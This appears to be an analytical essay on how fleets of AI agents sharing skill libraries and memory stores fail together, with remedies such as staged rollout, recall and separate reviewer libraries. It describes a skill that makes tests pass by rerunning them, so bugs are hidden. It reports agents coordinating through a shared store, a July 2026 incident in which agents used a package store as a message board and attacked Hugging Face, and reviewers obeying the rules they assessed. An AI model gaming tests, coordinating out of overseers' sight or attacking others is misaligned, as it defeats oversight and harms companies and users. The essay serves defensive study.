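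A clean audit can also create false confidence. If 50 independent agents all pass, auditors can be 95% confident that the rate of misbehaviour is below 5.8%. If one shared condition determines whether all 50 misbehave, the auditors have made only one observation, and the same calculation rules out only rates above 95%. Inspecting one agent a day for 50 days would be much more informative. The chance of finding the shared problem is then again about 39%, provided that the bad days occur independently.

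Auditors also have to recognize the problem when they see it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged an obvious error 91% of the time but a plausible wrong value only 59% of the time. A test that passes after reruns looks plausible. An auditing agent that reads the company's library may regard the reruns as correct procedure and find nothing wrong, even if it inspects on the right day.

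### When a shared flaw is easier to find

The audit example assumes the flaw is visible only on rare days. If a shared flaw is always active, inspecting one agent is as good as inspecting all 1,000. By contrast, if only one of the 1,000 agents has a flaw, an audit of 50 has a 5% chance of including that agent.

The rerun rule can be either kind of flaw, depending on what the auditor looks for. The rule does harm only when a change contains an intermittent bug, but the agents use it whenever a test fails. Suppose each agent has a 20% chance of a failed test each day, independently of the others. An auditor who reads ten agents' logs for one day then has an 89% chance of seeing the rule in use. An auditor who does not have the rule and checks how the agents got the tests to pass could find the problem long before a customer does.

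One correction to a centrally managed library also fixes every agent, whereas 1,000 separate bad habits would need 1,000 corrections. The rule may also be easier to notice when it arrives, because every agent's reruns increase at about the same time. A company with a shared library therefore has less reason to worry about flaws that are always active and more reason to worry about those that need an unusual trigger.

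### Acting alike and acting together

Agents can behave alike without affecting one another. They coordinate when what one agent does depends on what another has done or is likely to do. If 1,000 agents follow the rerun rule and all ignore the same kind of failure, an investigator might suspect that they are working together, but each has read the same instruction and would do the same without the other 999.

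A shared store can also make real coordination possible. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a place to save intermediate results. The instructions described this store as the agent's own workspace, but all four agents shared it. No prompt mentioned other agents. Two of the agents each had half the information needed for a joint answer. Two researchers built the experiment separately so that they could check one version against the other.

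With GPT-6 Astra, both agents in the pair submitted the correct joint answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. When the researchers gave each agent a private store and left the instructions unchanged, no pair succeeded, because the agents could no longer find and use each other's results.

One ordinary sentence in the prompt, which told agents to check their workspace again before submitting an answer, had a large effect. Without it, GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's result in only one of 50 runs in each version, down from all 50. They still checked the store at the start, when it was empty, but did not return after their partner had written to it. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents almost never saved their intermediate results, so their partners usually had nothing to find. When the researchers placed the missing value in the store beforehand, all four models they tested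 used it.

Abrahamsson and colleagues separate three claims: that an agent read another's result, that the result changed what it did, and that the other agent wrote the result for someone else to read. Their experiment establishes the first two but not the third, and some of the evidence points against the third. GPT-6 Astra agents saved their results in all 50 runs whether the store was shared or private, as an agent keeping notes for itself would. In the recorded reasoning of 381 agents that had read another agent's value, a search found only 21 that mentioned another party. None of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents did. The search may have missed some mentions, but these agents could apparently coordinate without knowing that they had a partner.

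The study also found a case in which similar habits looked like coordination. In one version, GPT-5 nano agents read values written by others in 17 of 50 runs. Most of these reads happened because agents had independently chosen the same generic names, such as "calc" and "temp", and overwritten each other's notes, so an agent that went back for its own note found someone else's. When the researchers excluded reads of names that an agent had already used, only two of the 17 runs remained.

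An investigator could tell the two explanations apart by giving every agent its own copy of the company's library. Agents with the rerun rule would still behave alike, because every copy would contain it. Agents that depended on each other's entries would start to fail, as the arithmetic pairs did with the private store, unless they had another way to exchange information.

Even coordination that disappears when the shared store is removed may still be unintended. Better evidence of intent would be messages addressed to other agents, or behaviour that changes when an agent learns that others can read what it writes. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which agents in OpenAI's test environments used a shared store of software packages as a message board. An investigation counted about 1,200 agents on the board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging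 Face, a company that hosts AI models. The messages showed that the agents were organizing. A thousand identical logs of rerun tests would contain no such evidence, so the investigator should first check which skills the agents had loaded.

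## Ways to share without losing independence

A company could avoid correlated failures from a shared store by giving every agent a separate one, but each agent would then have to work out details such as the right Slack port for itself. Less drastic remedies keep the shared store but interrupt sharing at one point. Evidence from skill libraries supports some of these remedies, while others come from research on people or ordinary engineering practice.

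| Remedy | What it interrupts | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Limit who copies from whom | One agent's early success spreading to the whole group | Experiments with people, simulations and a few tests with language-model agents |
| Release entries gradually | A new entry reaching every agent at once | Ordinary software practice, with related trial stages in skill libraries |
| Retire entries | A weak entry staying in use | Tests on skill libraries |
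| Record origins and recall bad entries | A flaw surviving in copies and later lessons | Database practice and a few tests on agents' stores |
| Give overseers their own library | A worker's mistake reaching its reviewer | Reliability engineering and studies of reviewing agents |
| Develop several libraries apart | One early discovery shaping every later entry | Tests on skills and experiments with people |

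### Limiting who copies from whom

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a group finds better solutions when information spreads slowly. Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated problem solvers who copied the most successful member they could see. Groups whose members saw only a few neighbours did better in the long run than groups in which everyone saw everyone. But in the 256 web experiments reported in *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012), groups of 16 people did better when their networks spread information quickly, even on a problem that seemed to favour slow networks.

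Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, reproduced both results by changing how simulated agents copied. Slow networks performed better when agents copied the best performer among those they looked at, and fast networks performed better when agents copied the most common solution. Mason and Watts's participants seem to have favoured common solutions. Agents that use a skill store are usually closer to copying the best performer, because the store promotes the highest-scoring entry.

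The task matters too. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked groups of six people to develop a virtual medicine by combining three ingredients at a time. Discoveries followed two separate lines, and the best medicines needed an advanced ingredient from each. In some groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each of 72 trials, while in others people worked in pairs and occasionally someone moved between pairs.

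None of the fully connected groups found both advanced ingredients, while 7 of the 12 partly connected groups did. The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but on average they produced their best medicine after only 35 trials. By then they had gone so far along one line that a first step along the other would have lowered their score. Mason and Watts's participants, by contrast, could jump to any point on a map, so a group stuck on a poor solution could still escape with one lucky guess. Five of the partly connected groups also failed, and in three of those, all the pairs had happened to follow the same line.

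Slow networks also did better under some conditions in two later studies. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran data-science competitions, which are closer to agents' work than searching a map is. Groups on slow networks found better solutions in every trial. In the model in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), slow networks do better when people mostly copy, as agents do when they install someone else's skill, and fast networks do better when people mostly combine what they know.

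Tests with language-model agents have given mixed results. He et al. ran their search game on all eight of Mason and Watts's networks. When the prompt told agents to start with a random guess, the average payoff was about 2.3 points higher on the fastest network than on the slowest. With the original prompt there was no clear difference, and slow networks had no advantage even on the hardest landscapes. The instruction to start at random mattered much more than the network. But agents in this game could also jump anywhere, so the game does not test the kind of problem that Derex and Boyd used.

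In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had agents discuss and write over 10,000 research proposals. They found that dense communication made the agents converge sooner. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. A review, *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), describes a compromise in which agents explore widely at first and gain connections over time. GLM's agents also gained from spreading out their copying, which is consistent with this approach.

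The best case for fast sharing comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), which studied identical agents with a common workspace. Communication helped most when agents had enough computing power to build on each other's discoveries and an objective way to tell whether a discovery was an improvement. The rerun rule is dangerous partly because a passing test looks like objective evidence of improvement.

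Slower sharing therefore seems most promising when agents copy whatever scores best, when early choices make other approaches look unrewarding, and when there is time to combine results later. However, these experiments measured the quality of a group's solutions, not how often all its members failed together. A fast network could do better on those measures and still give every agent the same flaw.

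### Releasing new entries gradually

SkillClaw gives an accepted skill to every agent the next day. A company could instead give it to a random tenth of its agents and leave the others on the old version for a while, as software companies often do with new releases. A flaw would then reach fewer agents at first. The company could also compare the two groups, so it would be less likely to assume a task is hard when the skill is causing agents to make the same error.

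*EvoMoSkill* (2026) describes a related system in which each new skill begins as a candidate. Once it passes validation, it becomes an apprentice and is used for tasks. It can become established after further revision based on how those tasks go. These stages apply to skills, whereas a gradual rollout also divides the agents into groups.

A trial may have to last longer than a company expects. Suppose 1,000 agents each make one code change a day, and 100 of them receive the rerun rule. In the earlier example, agents missed a bug in 5% of changes with the rule and in 3.5% without it. Even if every missed bug were found immediately, the company would need about 18 days for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Some bugs take weeks to find. If a flaw does harm only on a random 1% of days, an 18-day trial has a 17% chance of including one of those days.

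A company can keep a small group of agents on the old version of the library indefinitely. Suppose a good skill raises each agent's success rate from 80% to 90%. If each of 1,000 agents does one job a day, holding back 50 of them raises the number of failures from 100 a day to 105. The company then always has some agents that do not depend on its newest skills, though they may still share older flaws with the rest.

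### Retiring entries

Some skill libraries already remove weak skills automatically. *SkillForge* (2026) reports a test on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, in which the system created 132 skills over 200 training steps and retired 32. The share of skills below the retirement threshold fell from 7.5% to 2.0%. *EvoMoSkill* retests its specialized skills on fixed tasks and retires any whose success rate stays well below what it was when the skill was admitted.

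The rerun rule would probably survive both systems. It scores well, and its success rate would not decline because the flaw was there from the start. An expiry date could catch skills that stay in the library because they score well. For example, every skill could lapse after 90 days unless someone validated it again. This would help only if the second validation differed from the first, since the same tests would approve the rule again. The reviews would also be a lot of work, at about 11 a day for a library of 1,000 skills.

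### Tracing and recalling a bad entry

Deleting the rerun rule leaves its copies and the entries derived from it in use. To find them, the company needs a record of each entry's origin, including its author, the entries and runs it was based on, and the validator that admitted it.

Li treats such records, and the ability to restore earlier versions, as part of managing a skill library. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and found more on accumulating and retrieving that information than on repairing or deleting it. They call rollback "the rarest capability". In their survey of self-evolving agents, which draws on 683 papers, Chen and colleagues conclude that evidence on repairing whatever was derived from a bad entry "remains sparse".

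Chen and colleagues also point out that recovery is harder to prove than an attack. One successful attack shows that a bad entry can do harm. To show that the harm is over, researchers have to check every place where the entry could affect an agent again, and then check once more after the system resumes learning.

Small gaps in the records compound. If each copy or revision keeps the link to its source 90% of the time, the company can trace 90% of direct copies but only 28% of copies twelve generations away, the distance that Seddik's popular web design guidelines had travelled.

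When a model relearns a lesson from old runs, the new lesson has no link to the original. A company could guard against such lessons by recording which skills each run loaded and, after a recall, excluding the affected runs from future learning. In the earlier calculation, a model's source records had a 20% chance of including an affected run, and the store had a 79% chance of admitting a flawed lesson within 30 nights. If exclusion cut the 20% to 2%, the 79% would fall to 14%. But the company would also lose some useful experience, and if nearly every coding run had loaded the recalled rule, it would lose nearly all its useful experience from coding.

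A recall also has to cover work that agents have already finished. Deleting the rerun rule does not remove the bugs it let through, so the company would need to retest every released change whose log shows a failed test followed by a pass.

### Separate sources for overseers

A reviewer with its own library can question a method that the worker's library recommends. Running the reviewer on a different base model helps little if both models follow the same flawed skill.

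Suppose a skill hides 3% of bugs from every agent that follows it, and a worker and its reviewer each miss 5% of the rest. Their other mistakes have a correlation of 0.36 if their base models are related and 0.26 if the models come from different families, as in one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons. With a shared library,

chance that both miss a bug = 0.03 + 0.97 × (0.05² + ρ × 0.05 × 0.95)

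If the reviewer has a separate library without the flaw, it misses only 5% of the hidden bugs, so the first term falls from 0.03 to 0.0015.

| Chance that both miss a bug | Related base models | Different model families |
|---|---|---|
| Shared library | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Separate libraries | 2.1% | 1.6% |

With a shared library, this chance cannot fall below 3%, whichever models the company chooses. A different model would help only if it recognized the flaw, which some models do more often than others. *DIVE* (Xiong, Payani and colleagues, 2026) found that skills developed with one model helped models from other families. A mistaken instruction could carry over in the same way.

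A second library may not be independent of the first. Zhu and colleagues found matches for two-thirds of the skills they examined, so libraries from different marketplaces could both contain the rerun rule. The company should therefore compare the libraries' origins and contents. It should also keep the reviewer's harness from loading the worker's skills as instructions, because some of the reviewing agents that Yang and colleagues tested obeyed the rules they were assessing. The reviewer needs evidence that the worker did not produce, such as customer complaints or the reviewer's own test runs.

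The drawbacks of keeping separate libraries are that someone has to maintain the second one and that a reviewer unfamiliar with a team's procedures will sometimes reject good work.

Validators can be independent too. In SkillClaw's trial, the same model wrote new skills and judged them. A company could instead test each skill on programs with planted bugs, or have a person read some of the runs. As with separately written programs, different methods may still miss the same faults. For example, tests with planted bugs will not expose the rerun rule if nobody thinks to include an intermittent bug.

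### Libraries developed apart

Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups succeeded because people worked apart before combining their discoveries. DIVE, a system from Xiong and colleagues, does something similar with written skills. It creates several groups of skills from different random samples of the same practice problems and revises each group separately. It then tests all the skills on a common set of problems and chooses a combination that works well together, with at most one skill from each group. The model answers each new problem once with each chosen skill and selects the answer it judges best.

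The table gives average accuracy on six kinds of mathematics and logic problems.

| Base model | One answer, no skill | Several answers and a vote, no skills | DIVE with one skill | DIVE with up to ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 52.3% | 67.7% | 60.7% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 73.9% | 86.8% | 81.9% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.6% | 69.0% | 71.7% | 86.1% |

Ten skills also give the model ten attempts, so the gap between the last two columns overstates the benefit of variety. But the larger set did much better than voting, which uses repeated attempts without skills. This is good evidence for keeping several skills rather than only the highest-scoring one.

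DIVE is weaker evidence of protection against shared flaws, because its practice problems came with correct answers, while a company often has only an imperfect measure of success. If ten teams developed coding skills separately but all scored them by whether tests passed, each team could arrive at the rerun rule.

Splitting a library may also leave the average number of failures unchanged. Suppose any library has a 5% chance of admitting a certain flaw. If 1,000 agents share one library, there is a 5% chance that all of them get the flaw. If they use ten independent libraries, with 100 agents each, the chance that at least one group gets it rises to 40%. The average is 50 affected agents in both cases, but with ten libraries, all 1,000 are extremely unlikely to be affected at once. Real libraries often draw on the same sources, so the protection would be weaker.

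### Finding out what is shared

A company cannot separate its agents' sources until it knows what the agents have in common. Nagaraj and Lee, of the US Federal Reserve, adapt the procedure banks use to manage the risks of their models, which begins with an inventory. For agents, a useful inventory would cover reviewers and validators as well as workers, and list each one's base model, skills and memories, and where each of these came from. A company that uses models from three vendors might look well diversified until the inventory showed that all its agents read the same testing skill.

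Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring cannot remove the risk from shared dependence, and that regulators and firms should limit the dependence before anything goes wrong. Their argument concerns base models and is strongest for irreversible harm, since part of it assumes that review cannot stop such an action in time. It therefore applies better to an agent that sends payments than to one whose code a company can withdraw. In their model of cyberattacks, firms left to themselves also spend too little on prevention. Firms that use public skills may also underspend, because when one pays for an independent library and finds a common bug, the others benefit without paying.

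A company can inventory only what it controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. When one organization governs every agent, it can inspect and change all of them. When several organizations work under agreed rules, those rules could require each to disclose its shared skills. Open environments have no central authority, and effective controls increasingly depend on public infrastructure and collective action.

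A company in an open environment cannot list the skills that strangers' agents have loaded, so it cannot tell how much those agents share with its own. Skill marketplaces could help by publishing how many listings descend from the same source and notifying everyone who installed a recalled skill. They would still miss copies that people had passed on privately.

### Slow additions and fast corrections

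Barriers that slow the spread of a flaw also slow the spread of its correction. In the rollout example, the rerun rule made each agent miss bugs in an extra 1.5% of changes. Limiting the rule to 100 of the 1,000 agents for 18 days would prevent about 240 missed bugs. But if all 1,000 agents already had the rule, limiting the correction to 100 of them for 18 days would lead to about 240 more missed bugs than correcting all of them at once.

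It therefore makes sense to release new entries slowly and withdraw bad ones quickly. Withdrawal is usually safer than release because it returns agents to a version the company has already used. Fast withdrawal still needs safeguards. Ding and colleagues list rollback as a new target for attackers, and anyone who could trigger a rollback might remove a useful safety rule from every agent at once.

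Duplicated search may waste less effort than it first appears, since copying gave the agents in Jha and colleagues' study no clear advantage when token use was equal. But a company whose agents must discover hundreds of local facts would waste more by keeping those agents apart.

Such facts are also the safest things to share. If one agent finds the correct port for a messaging service, others can check it with a single connection, and having ten agents try ten different ports adds little. Rules for judging work are riskier to share, since a reviewer must be able to disagree with them. ShareMem already keeps users' preferences out of its common pool. A company could similarly share ports and file paths with every agent, while keeping separate rules for its workers and reviewers about when a test has passed.
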